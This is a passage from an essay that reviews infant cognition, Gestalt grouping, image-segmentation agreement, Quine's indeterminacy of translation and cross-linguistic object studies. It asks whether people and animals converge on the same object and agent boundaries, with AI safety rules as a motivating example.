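The rod experiments are less open to this objection. A fixed preference for gaps couldn't explain why four-month-olds looked longer at the broken rod only after seeing certain displays, or why newborns looked longer at the complete one. But the interpretation of the newborn result still depends on assuming that they preferred novelty. If they preferred what was familiar, their longer looking at the complete rod would mean that they had seen the rod as complete during habituation. A preference for familiarity is unlikely after full habituation, though the looking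 times alone can't rule it out. Another 22 newborns took part but were excluded because they fell asleep, cried or fussed too much.

Studies without habituation are harder to interpret. Méary, Kitromilides and colleagues (2007), in *Four-Day-Old Human Neonates Look Longer at Non-Biological Motions*, suggest that newborns expect a dot to move as living bodies do, and look longer when it does not. In other experiments, newborns looked longer at biological motion, and researchers took that as evidence of an inborn interest in living things. Either result shows that newborns can tell the two kinds of motion apart, but neither gives much support to a theory that can explain both.

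In *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know* (2024), Spelke answers critics who think she reads too much into looking times. She points out that experiments on infants' reaching, and on animals that walk towards what they prefer, also support the findings about objects. This is a good reply for moving and hidden objects, where different methods produce similar results in infants and chicks, but claims about goals depend more on looking times alone.

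### The dispute over helpers

The best-known failure to replicate concerns a more ambitious claim, that infants prefer characters who help others. In a 2007 experiment, Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that repeatedly failed to climb a hill. One character then pushed it up and another pushed it down. Offered both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports an attempt by 37 laboratories to repeat this. In that study, 49 percent of the infants analyzed chose the helper, about what would be expected by chance.

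The question is still open. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, used a different story, in which one puppet drops its ball and another either returns it or takes it away. Infants looked more at the helper, but showed no reliable preference if each puppet had acted out of character even once. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin also note that infants prefer helpers overall when researchers pool all the studies, including the failures. Spelke accepts that infants sometimes favour the helper but doubts that they understand helping. They may be more interested in the helper because it completes the action and lets something new happen.

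This dispute has limited bearing on agent boundaries, because an infant could see all three shapes as agents without caring which one was helpful. The failed replication weakens the case for an inborn moral sense, and so for the idea that infants start with anything like a protected boundary. It doesn't affect the evidence from the rod, the chicks or even Woodward's reaching hand.

### Inborn and natural

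Spelke now calls a cognitive system innate if it works the first time an infant gets usable information about the things it applies to. An inborn boundary isn't necessarily a natural abstraction, because convergence requires observers to reach the same boundary independently, and inheritance is a kind of copying. If chicks and infants inherited the same expectations about objects from their common ancestor, which lived roughly 320 million years ago, they are more like two copies of one neural network than two independent learners.

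Spelke's evidence points towards inheritance. She argues that core knowledge is ancient, partly because humans and other animals use corresponding parts of the brain for it. The stronger this argument is, the less the agreement between chicks and infants counts as convergence. Learning may still play a part. Spelke speculates that brain activity before birth may simulate moving objects, much as activity in the eyes of fetal mice simulates what an animal sees as it moves forward. A chick could then hatch with an expectation learned from this activity, but the activity itself would still be a product of evolution.

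A defender of natural abstractions can treat evolution as the learner. The descendants of that common ancestor have lived in forests, deserts and oceans, and have ranged in size from hummingbirds to whales. If grouping things by common motion had led them to predict badly, natural selection would probably have changed the rule in some of them. The rule's survival is therefore evidence that it tracks something real and useful in all those places. This argument supports the object boundaries that infants and chicks share, although all these animals live among solid things that mostly hold together.

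The argument is weaker for agents, because evolution can favour a bias that is often wrong. Mistaking a falling branch for a predator wastes a few seconds, but the opposite mistake can be fatal. Suppose that one sudden movement in a hundred comes from a predator, that fleeing uses one unit of energy, and that failing to flee from a predator does as much harm as losing a thousand units. An animal that always flees loses one unit per movement, compared with an average of ten if it never flees. It therefore does better to treat every such movement as an agent's, even though it will be wrong 99 times in a hundred. Many species could share this bias and so agree about which things are agents, while all counting far too many things as agents.

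## Do grouping rules and hand-drawn outlines follow structure in natural scenes?

Infants find objects mainly by watching what moves together, but adults can easily divide a still photograph. Psychologists have been listing the rules adults use since the 1920s. Researchers have compared these rules with measurements of natural scenes and found that some are good guides to which edges belong together. People who outline the same photograph also tend to draw compatible boundaries, although they often disagree about how finely to divide the scene.

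### Five cues in one figure

In an X made of black dots on white paper, neighbouring dots within each stroke are close together, so you see lines rather than scattered dots. Psychologists call this cue proximity. You will probably see two straight lines crossing, although the same dots could form two Vs whose points touch, one opening to the left and the other to the right. This preference for smooth lines is called good continuation.

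Adding a column of dots across the open end of each V makes the figure look more like two triangles touching at a corner, because people tend to group elements that form a closed shape (closure). Colouring one triangle red and the other blue strengthens this effect (similarity). If all the dots in one of the original strokes then slide across the page together while the rest stay still, that stroke will probably stand out again as one thing (common fate). Infants used this last cue to connect the two ends of a rod moving behind a block.

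These are the classic cues of Gestalt psychology, a school that Max Wertheimer and his colleagues founded in Germany in the 1910s. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Gestalt Perception*, a large majority of people see such figures as the cues predict. The role of closure is less certain than it looks. *A Century of Gestalt Psychology in Visual Perception* (Wagemans, Elder and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which people found closed, roughly circular outlines in clutter more easily than open ones. Most of this advantage disappeared when later researchers matched the outlines more carefully for smoothness.

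### Brain or world?

Agreement about the X could come from the brain alone. Wolfgang Köhler, another founder of the school, thought grouping resulted from electrical fields in the brain. In the 1950s, experimenters put metal strips and pins into the visual cortex of monkeys to short-circuit any such fields, and the monkeys could still tell shapes apart. This ruled out Köhler's mechanism, but some other feature of primate brains could still explain the cues, even if they are of no use.

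Brunswik and Kamiya (1953), in *Ecological cue-validity of proximity and of other Gestalt factors*, proposed that grouping cues work because they reflect regularities in the world. If nearby parts of an image usually belong to the same thing, an observer who groups them will usually be right. Brunswik (1956), in *Psychology and the Representative Design of Experiments*, distinguished a cue's ecological validity, which is how well it predicts what an observer wants to know, from its utilization, which is how much the observer relies on it. Ideally the two would match. No single cue is reliable enough, so an observer has to combine several and make a best guess. In Brunswik's survey of everyday size judgments, the size of an object's image in the eye had a validity of 0.70 as a cue to the object's real size. People's judgments, which also drew on other cues, reached 0.99.

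Guesses based on grouping rules can fail when an animal is camouflaged. Wagemans and colleagues give the example of a leopard, which is easy to see in a tree against the sky but hard to see against mottled leaves, because similarity then groups its spots with the foliage. As soon as the leopard moves, common fate separates it from the leaves.

If grouping is a guess about the world, it should depend on where things are, not just on where their images fall in the eye. Wagemans and colleagues describe a 1964 test in which Irvin Rock and Leonard Brosgole showed people a grid of glowing beads in a dark room. The beads were closer together vertically than horizontally, so people facing the grid saw columns. Rock and Brosgole then slanted the grid so that the beads' images in the eye were closer together horizontally. People looking with one eye couldn't see the slant and now saw rows, while people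 looking with both eyes could see it and still saw columns.

At least one proposed cue fits Brunswik's idea less well. People seem to group dots that change at the same moment, even if some get brighter while others get darker. Wagemans and colleagues find it hard to think of natural objects whose parts behave like this. Other researchers have suggested that the effect comes from flaws in the displays, so it may not be a real exception.

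### How a cue changes the odds

Bayes' rule makes the idea of a bet precise. Suppose an observer wants to know whether two edges in a photograph belong to the same object. For any cue,

odds after seeing the cue = odds before × P(cue | same object) / P(cue | different objects).

The fraction on the right is the cue's likelihood ratio. Suppose one pair of edges in ten belongs to the same object, so the odds begin at 1 to 9. Two edges line up smoothly in 60 percent of the pairs that share an object and 15 percent of those that don't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. If the observer sees that the edges line up, the odds rise to 4 to 9, or a probability of 0.31. If the edges are also close together, and closeness has a likelihood ratio of 12, the odds rise to 48 to 9, or a probability of 0.84. A difference in brightness with a likelihood ratio of one half would then lower the probability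 to 0.73.

People combine grouping cues roughly by multiplying their odds. In one set of experiments, people briefly saw grids of dots in which proximity favoured one grouping and similarity sometimes favoured another. The effects of the two cues added up on a log-odds scale.

Multiplying is correct only if the cues are independent, both among pairs of edges that share an object and among pairs that don't. If smooth alignment added no information beyond proximity, the correct odds in the example would be 12 to 9, and the probability would be 0.57 instead of 0.84. Taylor and colleagues call proximity and alignment highly correlated in natural scenes, but the study described next found them approximately uncorrelated when suitably defined. That study compared only edges that follow one another along a contour, whereas the earlier work cited by Taylor and colleagues used pairs at any distance.

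### Measuring edges in photographs

Elder and Goldberg (2002), in *Ecological statistics of Gestalt laws for the perceptual organization of contours*, estimated these likelihood ratios from photographs. People traced the contours they saw, and a computer matched each tracing to a sequence of short edges it had detected in the image. Elder and Goldberg then compared pairs of consecutive edges on a traced contour with pairs picked at random.

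Proximity was the most powerful cue, removing about 75 percent of the uncertainty about whether two edges followed one another. Good continuation and similarity of brightness each removed about 10 percent. For an observer who starts at even odds, removing 75 percent of the uncertainty is like becoming 96 percent sure of the answer, and removing 10 percent is like becoming 68 percent sure.

The measurements also closely matched how people group dots. In Elder and Goldberg's photographs, the frequency of a gap between neighbouring edges fell as the gap grew, in proportion to the gap raised to the power −2.92. In a 1961 experiment on dot patterns, Tadasu Oyama had found that the strength of grouping fell with distance in the same way, with an exponent of −2.89. Under either rule, doubling a gap makes it seven to eight times weaker as evidence for grouping, whatever its original size. An observer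 can therefore use the same rule from near or far, which would help observers of different sizes agree.

A year earlier, Wilson Geisler and colleagues had recorded the distance, direction and difference in angle between pairs of edges in natural images. They worked out how much more often each arrangement occurred among edges on the same contour than among edges on different contours. Edges on the same contour tended to lie along a smooth curve. Geisler and colleagues turned these figures into a rule that links pairs of edges and then joins the links into chains. The rule accurately predicted how well people could find a winding line of short dashes hidden among randomly placed ones. According to Wagemans and colleagues, people combined proximity and good continuation in a roughly optimal way.

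*The Effect of Local Orientation Change on the Detection of Contours* points out that statistics about pairs of edges can't directly show whether long contours keep to one steady curve. Elder Lab's *Contour Stats* compared edges further apart on the same traced contour and found that good continuation is most informative for neighbouring edges and about half as informative for edges 64 steps apart.

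The best weights also depend on where an observer lives. Elder Lab found that the angles between edges are distributed differently on manufactured and natural objects, so an observer raised among buildings and one raised in a forest should rely on good continuation to different degrees. Brunswik expected such differences, agreeing with a colleague that psychological regularities that seem universal may hold only in a limited environment. His example was binocular depth perception, which misleads people in a culture full of flat pictures and optical instruments.

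### Outlining the same photographs

Martin, Fowlkes and colleagues (2001), in *A Database of Human Segmented Natural Images*, asked people to decide how many things are in a scene, which tracing a single contour doesn't require. The first participants were students in a graduate course on computer vision. Using a program that let them split and adjust regions, they divided each photograph into pieces that each represented "a distinguished thing" in the image. The researchers kept the instructions deliberately vague. All the pieces were supposed to be about equally important, and the students could choose how many to make, though the researchers suggested between 2 and 20.

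The published results cover 150 outlines that 10 people drew of 50 greyscale photographs. Thirty of the photographs had three or more outlines. By publication, 25 people had drawn 3,000 outlines of 800 photographs, and a later version of the collection with 500 photographs became a standard test for computer vision.

Some outlines of a given photograph contained ten times as many pieces as others. Martin and colleagues argued that people see a scene as a hierarchy, in which a person has a head, arms and trunk, and a head has eyes and a mouth. They attributed much of the variation to people outlining the same hierarchy at different levels, rather than to real disagreement. If one observer draws a whole person and another draws the head, arms and trunk separately, every piece in the second outline fits inside a piece of the first. Martin and colleagues call the second outline a refinement of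 the first and count the two as consistent.

Their error score works pixel by pixel. Let *R*(*S*, *p*) be the piece of outline *S* that contains pixel *p*. The error at that pixel is the fraction of this piece that lies outside the corresponding piece of the other outline:

*E*(*S*₁, *S*₂, *p*) = |*R*(*S*₁, *p*) \ *R*(*S*₂, *p*)| / |*R*(*S*₁, *p*)|.

This is zero wherever the piece in *S*₁ fits inside the piece in *S*₂. The global error averages *E* over the whole picture in each direction and takes the smaller average, so refinement adds no error only if the same outline is the finer one throughout. The local error takes the smaller value at each pixel before averaging, so refinement also adds no error when one person divided the sky more finely and the other the ground.

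Two outlines of the same photograph had an average global error of 0.11 and an average local error of 0.07, compared with 0.39 and 0.30 for outlines of different photographs. The two groups hardly overlapped, and a cut-off of 0.12 on the local error misclassified only 5.9 percent of pairs. People clearly responded to what was in each photograph, and mostly divided the same photograph in compatible ways.

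The choice of photographs and participants probably made agreement easier. Martin and colleagues used only photographs with at least one discernible object, and left out images such as marble textures and neon reflections on wet concrete. The students all had human vision, took the same university course, and had seen the same sample outlines. Their agreement is good evidence that the task has fairly definite answers for people like them, but weaker evidence that very different observers would agree.

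### When a score doesn't forgive

Other scores penalize differences in granularity. Covering matches each piece of one outline with the piece of the other that fits it best, divides the area the two pieces share by the area they cover together, and averages the results, weighted by piece size. The Rand index is the fraction of pixel pairs that both outlines group together or both separate. The table compares the scores for some invented outlines of a picture made of 100 equal squares. A perfect match gets 0 on the two error scores and 1 on covering and the Rand index.

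| Two outlines of the same picture | Global error | Local error | Covering | Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A whole person (40 squares); the same person cut in half at the waist | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| A person in halves beside a whole dog (20 squares each); a whole person beside a dog in halves | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Left half and right half; top half and bottom half | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
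| A person (40 squares) and the background; no division at all | 0 | 0 | 0.52 or 0.60 | 0.52 |

In the third row, each piece cuts across both pieces of the other outline, much as a trout-turkey cuts across a trout. All four scores show serious disagreement here. The last row shows a weakness of the forgiving scores, which give someone who draws nothing perfect agreement with everyone. Covering has two values there because it depends on which outline one starts from. Martin and colleagues say that their scores are meaningful only when the two outlines have about the same number of pieces. Some of their human outlines didn't meet this condition, so the low average error partly reflects outlines too coarse to conflict much with any other. But coarseness can't be the whole explanation, because the errors between different photographs were much higher.

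*Machine learning of hierarchical clustering to segment 2D and 3D images* (2013) lists human agreement scores for the later collection of 500 photographs. People score 0.72 for covering, 0.88 for the Rand index, and 0.80 for how well their boundary lines match. They score 1.17 for variation of information, a measure on which identical outlines score zero.

These figures are less impressive than the earlier ones. Two unrelated divisions of a picture into ten equal pieces would still have a Rand index of about 0.82, because most pairs of pixels would be in different pieces in both. Cutting one large person in half is enough to lower covering to 0.80, so a figure of 0.72 could result from differences in granularity, conflicting boundaries, or both. The low errors in the first study suggest that granularity accounts for much of the disagreement, but the two sets of figures come from different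 collections, so we can't subtract one from the other to find out how much.

All the scores that compare regions also give more weight to large areas than to small ones. Suppose a person fills 20 squares of the picture, including one for the hand, and holds a stick that fills one more. One observer outlines the person and the stick separately. Another groups the hand with the stick instead of with the rest of the person. They disagree about the kind of boundary that would matter for a safety rule, but the global error is only 0.01. Human outlines could therefore have an average error of 0.11, or far less, and still conflict about every hand and stick in the collection.

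### People compared with people

The measurements of cues partly depend on human outlines, so they and the agreement between outlines support each other less than they seem to. Martin and colleagues tested Brunswik's idea by calculating how likely two points were to lie in the same piece of a human outline. The probability was near 1 for points very close together and fell steadily with distance. Points of equal brightness shared a piece about 60 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for points that differed most in brightness. They concluded that proximity and similarity are useful cues.

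If the students had ignored the photographs and cut each one into the same nine rectangles, proximity would still have looked like a useful cue, because nearby points would still have been more likely to share a piece. Similarity would probably have seemed to work a little too, because nearby points tend to be about equally bright. Statistics from human outlines show which cues predict how people divide a scene. Using them to show which cues predict the scene's own divisions assumes that people divide it correctly, which is the question at issue.

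Much of the research depends on people segmenting images by hand. Geisler (2006) says that once they have done so, estimating the probabilities of different edge arrangements is straightforward. Burge, Fowlkes and Banks found that the object is more often on the convex side of a contour than on the concave side, and more often below a horizontal contour than above it. But they measured this on images that people had annotated, and people already tend to see convex regions as objects.

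The close match between Oyama's exponent and Elder and Goldberg's is open to the same doubt. Mariano Sigman and colleagues measured how edge-detector responses were related across natural images without asking anyone to trace contours. Their exponent was only about −0.6, which means that doubling a gap weakens the relation by a factor of about 1.5. Wagemans and colleagues reasonably explain the difference by noting that Sigman's pairs included many edges from unrelated contours, or from no contour at all. But Elder and Goldberg relied on people to decide which edges were related, so the close match is partly between two sets of human judgments.

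The evidence from human tracings is only partly circular, because people could trace only edges that were actually in the photographs. Norbert Krüger, and later Sigman and colleagues, also found without any tracing that edges in natural images tend to line up or lie along a common curve. This regularity is in the images themselves, although it doesn't prove that the edges belong to the same object. *Unsupervised learning of features and object boundaries from local prediction* (2022) offers some further support. Its models learned only to predict one part of an image from nearby parts, and they produced contours fairly similar to human ones, though they often drew two lines where people drew one.

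A stronger test would use a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's outlines. Researchers could measure the distance to every point in a scene and see where it changes abruptly, or pull on things and record what moves together. Brunswik's survey of size judgments and the experiment with beads in a dark room both had such a standard, because the sizes of the objects and the distances between the beads didn't depend on anyone's judgment.

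But people can agree reliably even when there is no right answer. In *Bayesian Perceptual Grouping*, Feldman, Singh and Froyen consider a grid of dots spaced twice as far apart in one direction as in the other. People see lines running in the direction in which the dots are closer together, but there is no fact about whether the dots really lie in rows or in columns. The spacing is real and anyone can measure it, but people add the grouping into lines, and another observer could leave it out without being wrong about the dots.

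### One hierarchy, many levels

Suppose these doubts are unfounded, and everyone sees the same hierarchy of parts because the world is organized that way. This would rule out most possible divisions. For example, a body can be divided into ten parts: a head, a trunk, two hands, two feet, and the remainder of each arm and leg. There are 115,975 ways to sort these parts into groups. If people agree that hands belong to arms, that feet belong to legs, and that these limbs, the head and the trunk make up the person, only 17 ways to outline the body remain. The hierarchy gives no reason to prefer any of the 17, which range from a single outline around the whole person to a separate outline around each of the ten parts.

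The outlines also suggest no preferred level, since the regions had no typical size. Martin and colleagues found that the frequency of regions was almost exactly inversely proportional to their area, so regions of any given size were about ten times as common as regions ten times as large. This is partly because photographers stand at different distances from what they photograph.

It is also uncertain whether people share one hierarchy. Each person in the Berkeley studies outlined a photograph at only one level, so the researchers had to infer the rest. *Overlapping Visual Grouping Without Semantic Priors* (2026) notes that every outline in the later collection divides its image into regions that don't overlap, and so omits many other groupings the image supports, including shadows, reflections and markings. A participant who saw both a person and a hand-with-stick could not record both,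 because the hand would belong to two pieces. Researchers could test whether participants' hierarchies match by asking each person to outline the same photograph several times, coarsely and then finely. They could also let the pieces overlap, to test whether a hierarchy is the right description at all.

A safety rule could try to avoid choosing a level by protecting a person and every part below them in the hierarchy. A barber who cut someone's hair without asking would then break the rule, which seems right, but so would a nurse who cut an unconscious patient's hair to reach a wound. The hierarchy also continues upward, to the couple on the bench and the crowd in the square, and a rule that protected those groups would forbid an AI system from walking between two friends.

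## Do speakers of different languages pick out the same individuals?

The students who outlined the Berkeley photographs may have agreed partly because they shared words for people, heads and arms. Languages differ in which things they name and in how they count them. If these differences changed what speakers treat as one thing, much of the agreement between observers would come from sharing a language. Experiments suggest that speakers of English, Japanese, Mandarin and Yucatec Maya all see complex, cohesive objects as individuals. They differ more over simple lumps of material, and over how to divide a body into named parts or sort containers into named kinds.

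### Quine's rabbit

In his 1960 book *Word and Object*, the American philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist studying a language that no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past, and a local speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit" and tests the guess by pointing at things and asking "Gavagai?" The speaker agrees when there is a rabbit and disagrees when there isn't.

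These tests rule out many wrong guesses. If the speaker says no to a white cat, the word doesn't mean "white animal". But it could still mean "undetached rabbit part", such as an ear still on its rabbit, or "rabbit stage", a brief slice of a rabbit's life. Anyone who points at a rabbit also points at undetached rabbit parts and at a rabbit stage, so the speaker would agree on the same occasions whichever of the three the word meant.

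The linguist could try to rule out rabbit parts and rabbit stages by asking how many gavagai there are, or whether this is the same gavagai as before, because a rabbit has many parts and a rabbit stage is brief. But the linguist also has to translate "how many" and "same". The encyclopedia entry *Quine, Willard Van Orman* gives the example of a question that one linguist translates as "Is this the same rabbit as that?" and another could translate as asking whether this and that are rabbit stages in the same series. If each linguist adjusts the rest of the translation to match, both translations fit everything the speaker says.

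Quine thought that there is no right answer here for more evidence to reveal, as there ordinarily is when we are uncertain what a word means. In a passage quoted in *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), he held that only people's dispositions to speak, "known or unknown", could settle such questions. If two translations fit all those dispositions, no further fact makes one right and the other wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that the conclusion applies to every language, so it also covers an English speaker's use of "rabbit".

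Quine accepted that a working linguist would choose "rabbit", on the assumption that a short word probably refers to an "enduring and relatively homogeneous object" that moves as a whole against its background. Four-month-olds use much the same rule when they watch a rod move behind a block. But Quine considered the linguist's rule a practical habit that gave no insight into what the word really refers to.

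### New words for two-year-olds

Quine also thought that children learn from the grammar of counting to think of the world as containing objects. In English, this grammar separates count nouns, such as "cup", from mass nouns, such as "water". Barner and Snedeker (2006) describe it as the walls of an "intellectual chimney" that a child climbs to reach ideas like that of an enduring physical object. The psychologist John Macnamara proposed the reverse, that children already distinguish objects from substances and use the distinction to learn the grammar.

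Soja, Carey and Spelke (1991), in *Ontological categories guide young children's inductions of word meaning*, tested Quine's theory on two-year-olds who had only partly learned this grammar. An experimenter showed a child something unfamiliar, such as a T-shaped metal pipe fitting, and called it "my blicket". The child then had to choose which was the blicket, a plastic fitting of the same shape or several pieces of metal. On other trials the experimenter named a substance, such as a pile of hand cream. The child then chose between a different substance in the same arrangement and more hand cream in a different number of piles.

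In the second experiment, the solid things had simple shapes and the substances had elaborate ones, so that a striking shape couldn't explain the results. The 24 younger children, aged about two, matched shape and number on 89 percent of trials with solid things and 32 percent of trials with substances. For 24 children about seven months older, the figures were 91 and 16 percent. The younger children who used more count-noun grammar in their speech did no better than those who used less.

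Another 12 children chose which things to play with, without hearing any names. They picked the whole object over the pieces 65 percent of the time, so a preference for whole objects explains only part of the 89 percent. Critics suggested that children just extend words for solid things by shape. *Perception, ontology, and word meaning* (Soja, Carey and Spelke, 1992) acknowledges experiments in which three-year-olds did this with count nouns. But in an earlier experiment by Soja, children of two and a half chose the matching shape only 73 percent of the time when the alternative was a whole object of a different shape. They did better when the alternative was a set of broken pieces, which suggests that they expected a blicket to be one whole thing.

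The experiments are good evidence against Quine's theory of development, but they do not address his argument about reference. The plastic fitting has undetached parts and temporal stages, just as the metal one did. A child who took "blicket" to mean "undetached part of a pipe fitting" would also choose the plastic fitting over loose pieces of metal.

### Candles and wax

The two-year-olds hadn't mastered English grammar, but they had heard it all their lives, so a stronger test is to compare speakers of languages that count differently. In Yucatec Maya, an indigenous language of Mexico, a speaker can't put a number directly in front of a noun. *Interaction of Language Type and Referent Type in the Development of Nonverbal Classification Preferences* (Lucy and Gaskins, 2003) gives the example of *kib'*, which can refer to a candle but is closer in meaning to "wax". To count candles, a speaker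 says something like "one long thin wax".

Lucy and Gaskins showed people a plastic comb with a handle and asked whether it was more like a wooden comb with a handle or a plastic comb without one. Over many such sets, 12 English-speaking adults chose the object made of the same material 23 percent of the time, and 12 Yucatec speakers did so 61 percent of the time. With toothpaste, beads and other things that hold a shape only temporarily, the figures were 34 and 53 percent, and the difference was not statistically reliable.

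Seven-year-olds in both groups matched stable objects by material only 12 percent of the time. By age nine, English speakers did so 18 percent of the time and Yucatec speakers 42 percent. Lucy and Gaskins conclude that language shaped the preference, because the children's speech already differed at seven, before their sorting did. The Yucatec children could also have learned other things in those two years, such as which materials are useful around the house. Japanese is a helpful comparison because its speakers count in a similar way to Yucatec speakers but belong to a very different culture.

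### English and Japanese

*A cross-linguistic study of early word meaning* (Imai and Gentner, 1997) compared English and Japanese speakers in four age groups, from early two-year-olds to adults. Participants were taught new words for three kinds of thing: complex objects such as a lemon juicer, simple objects such as a kidney-shaped piece of wax, and substances such as sand arranged in a distinctive shape. Even the youngest Japanese speakers extended words for complex objects to things of the same shape and words for substances to things of the same material. For simple objects, English speakers used shape, Japanese adults mostly used material, and Japanese children divided about equally between the two. For substances, English speakers had no clear preference between shape and material.

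Imai and Mazuka (2007), in *Language-Relative Construal of Individuation Constrained by Universal Ontology*, repeated the comparison without new words. They showed participants the same kinds of thing and asked which of two alternatives was "the same" as the original. Each language group had 15 adults and 14 four-year-olds. The last two rows come from a later experiment in which English-speaking adults heard a new noun used as either a count noun or a mass noun.

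| Choices that matched shape | Complex objects | Simple objects | Substances |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking adults, no new word | 95% | 73% | 50% |
| Japanese-speaking adults, no new word | 80% | 27% | 17% |
| English-speaking four-year-olds, no new word | 57% | 45% | 32% |
| Japanese-speaking four-year-olds, no new word | 63% | 30% | 9% |
| English-speaking adults, count noun | 93% | 79% | 50% |
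| English-speaking adults, mass noun | 48% | 15% | 13% |

Adults in both groups mostly treated a lemon juicer as an object of a certain shape, but they differed sharply over whether to treat the wax kidney that way. Mass-noun grammar made English speakers choose material for simple objects even more often than Japanese speakers did. English speakers could evidently think of the kidney as a piece of wax, but they usually needed a prompt.

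The results also depend on the objects tested. English-speaking four-year-olds chose the material match for 55 percent of Imai and Mazuka's simple objects, while English-speaking seven-year-olds chose it for 12 percent of Lucy and Gaskins's stable objects. This gap is about as large as the one between English-speaking and Japanese-speaking adults, though the children's ages may explain some of it.

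In another experiment, 28 Japanese four-year-olds could choose as many items as they liked. For simple objects, children who heard no new word chose both the item with the same shape and the item made of the same material on 43 percent of trials, compared with about 10 percent for children who heard a new word. Those who heard the word seem to have assumed that it must mean either a kind of object or a kind of material, even though Japanese grammar doesn't indicate which.

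### Seeing a thing or reading a question?

In *Words as Windows to Thought*, Barner, Li and Snedeker (2010) argue that the differences come from how people interpret a question, not from how they perceive objects. In "Look at the blicket", "blicket" could be a count noun or a mass noun. Most English nouns are count nouns, so an English speaker can reasonably guess that it names a countable thing, and so favour shape. A Japanese speaker doesn't have this reason to favour shape.

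Speakers of English, Japanese and Mandarin gave similar ratings of how object-like unfamiliar things were. But Mandarin–English bilinguals applied a new word to things of the same shape more often when tested in English than in Mandarin. In another test, people decided who had more of something, such as a person with six tiny keys or a person with a few large ones. English and Japanese speakers both judged keys by number and sugar by volume. English speakers also judged "furniture" by number, even though it is a mass noun. They judged "chocolate" by number or volume depending on the grammar, and Japanese speakers' judgments fell in between.

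Imai and Mazuka's adults disagreed about the wax kidney without hearing a new noun, which is harder to explain this way. *Language and thought in bilinguals* reports a similar difference in whether people matched unfamiliar objects by shape or colour, and Japanese–English bilinguals' preferences varied with how well they knew their second language. Perhaps people silently name what they see before deciding what is similar to it. One could test this by having them repeat numbers aloud while they sort, which would make silent naming difficult.

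Lee and Papafragou (2026), in *Shared Principles of Individuation Underpin Object–Event Correspondences Cross‐Linguistically*, used a task that depends less on interpreting words. They showed 48 English speakers and 47 Mandarin speakers a picture for a tenth of a second, then, three seconds later, a version with two vertical strips swapped. Both groups noticed the change more often in objects, such as a vase, than in substances, such as clay, and language made no detectable difference. The Mandarin speakers also knew some English, but their proficiency didn't affect their results. This supports a shared distinction between objects and substances, but the pictures showed familiar things, not the ambiguous lumps that speakers had disagreed about.

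The reply is probably right about perception, since none of these studies suggests that Japanese speakers fail to see the edge of the wax kidney. But individuation also involves deciding what counts as the same thing later. Two observers who agree exactly about a boundary could still disagree later about whether what was inside it has been destroyed. If someone melts the kidney and pours it into a bowl, an observer who was tracking the object will think it is gone, while one who was tracking the wax will think it is still there.

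This problem may be less serious for people and animals than for lumps of wax. In Lucy's earlier experiments with pictures, English and Yucatec speakers paid similar attention to the number of animals and differed mainly in how much attention they paid to the number of tools.

### Arms, bottles and half a flower

The names of body parts vary too. The Russian word *ruka* usually covers both the hand and the arm, and *noga* covers the foot and the leg. Russian speakers can still distinguish the hand from the arm, and they have a more specific word for the hand when they need one. Both "hand" and *ruka* fit the hierarchy of body parts, because one begins at the wrist and the other at the shoulder. Each of these joints separates parts that can move independently. But a rule against touching someone's hand would forbid more if a translator translated "hand" as *ruka*.

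Containers don't divide sharply into kinds. Imai and Mazuka describe a 1999 study in which Barbara Malt and colleagues asked speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese to sort various containers. The groups differed considerably when they sorted by name, but agreed much more when they sorted by overall similarity or by function. They seem to have seen roughly the same resemblances but divided them up differently. This is a problem for the claim that there is a discrete set of good categories in the world, although each container is still a single object whatever people call it.

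The variation in these studies fits fairly well with Wentworth's view that cultures rarely single out entirely different objects, such as the north half of a flower. Someone who knows that a thing is a candle can predict how it will burn, and someone who knows that it is wax can predict that it will soften in the sun. Languages differ in which of these useful facts a noun conveys. But the experiments didn't test how readily people could learn a word for an object such as half a comb and the air beside it.

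### What quick learning shows

Susan Carey notes in *Do Constraints on Word Meanings Reflect Prelinguistic Cognitive Architecture?* (1997) that children often reach the adult meaning of an ordinary word after one or a few encounters. So, as in Wentworth's example of the apple, they must favour a few meanings from the start.

When children learn a word quickly, this shows that they divide up the world in the same way as the adults who teach it, but not that the world is really divided that way. If all humans naturally saw a dog and a nearby tree trunk as one thing, children would learn a word for the pair, such as "trog", just as quickly. The cross-language experiments make it unlikely that English grammar created the preference for whole objects, but they can't rule out that the preference is specific to human brains, because every participant was human.

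Quick learning doesn't answer Quine either. A child who took "rabbit" to refer to rabbit stages, and interpreted "same" and "one" to match, would learn as fast as other children and say the same things. Reference magnetism would favour rabbits because they are more natural than rabbit stages, but Quine would deny that this makes "rabbit" the correct translation. The theorems about natural latents also don't settle which translation is correct, because they treat variables that carry the same information as equivalent.

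A safety rule could probably still work despite this kind of indeterminacy. Anyone who injures a rabbit also injures undetached rabbit parts, so "never injure a gavagai" forbids the same acts on either translation. A problem would arise if an AI system translated "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part" but kept the ordinary meaning of "one". If told it could take one gavagai from a field, it might take an ear. That mistake would show in the system's behavior, so its designers could look for it by testing. They would also need to test whether the system treated a hand as ending at the wrist or the shoulder, and whether it treated a candle as still existing after being melted.

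## Do people agree on which things are agents?

People who agree about where an object begins and ends may still disagree about whether it is an agent. They rarely disagree when the object moves in ways that normally only living things do. They disagree much more about rivers, spirits and computer programs, and faulty perception doesn't seem to be the main reason.

### Two triangles and a disc

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes and asked 34 students to write down what happened in it. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. One student described the film almost entirely as geometry, though even she called the large triangle "he" at the end. The other 33 described living things, usually people and in two cases birds. All 33 wrote that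 the triangles fought and that the shapes moved the door. None wrote that the door moved a shape, so they also agreed that the door was not an agent.

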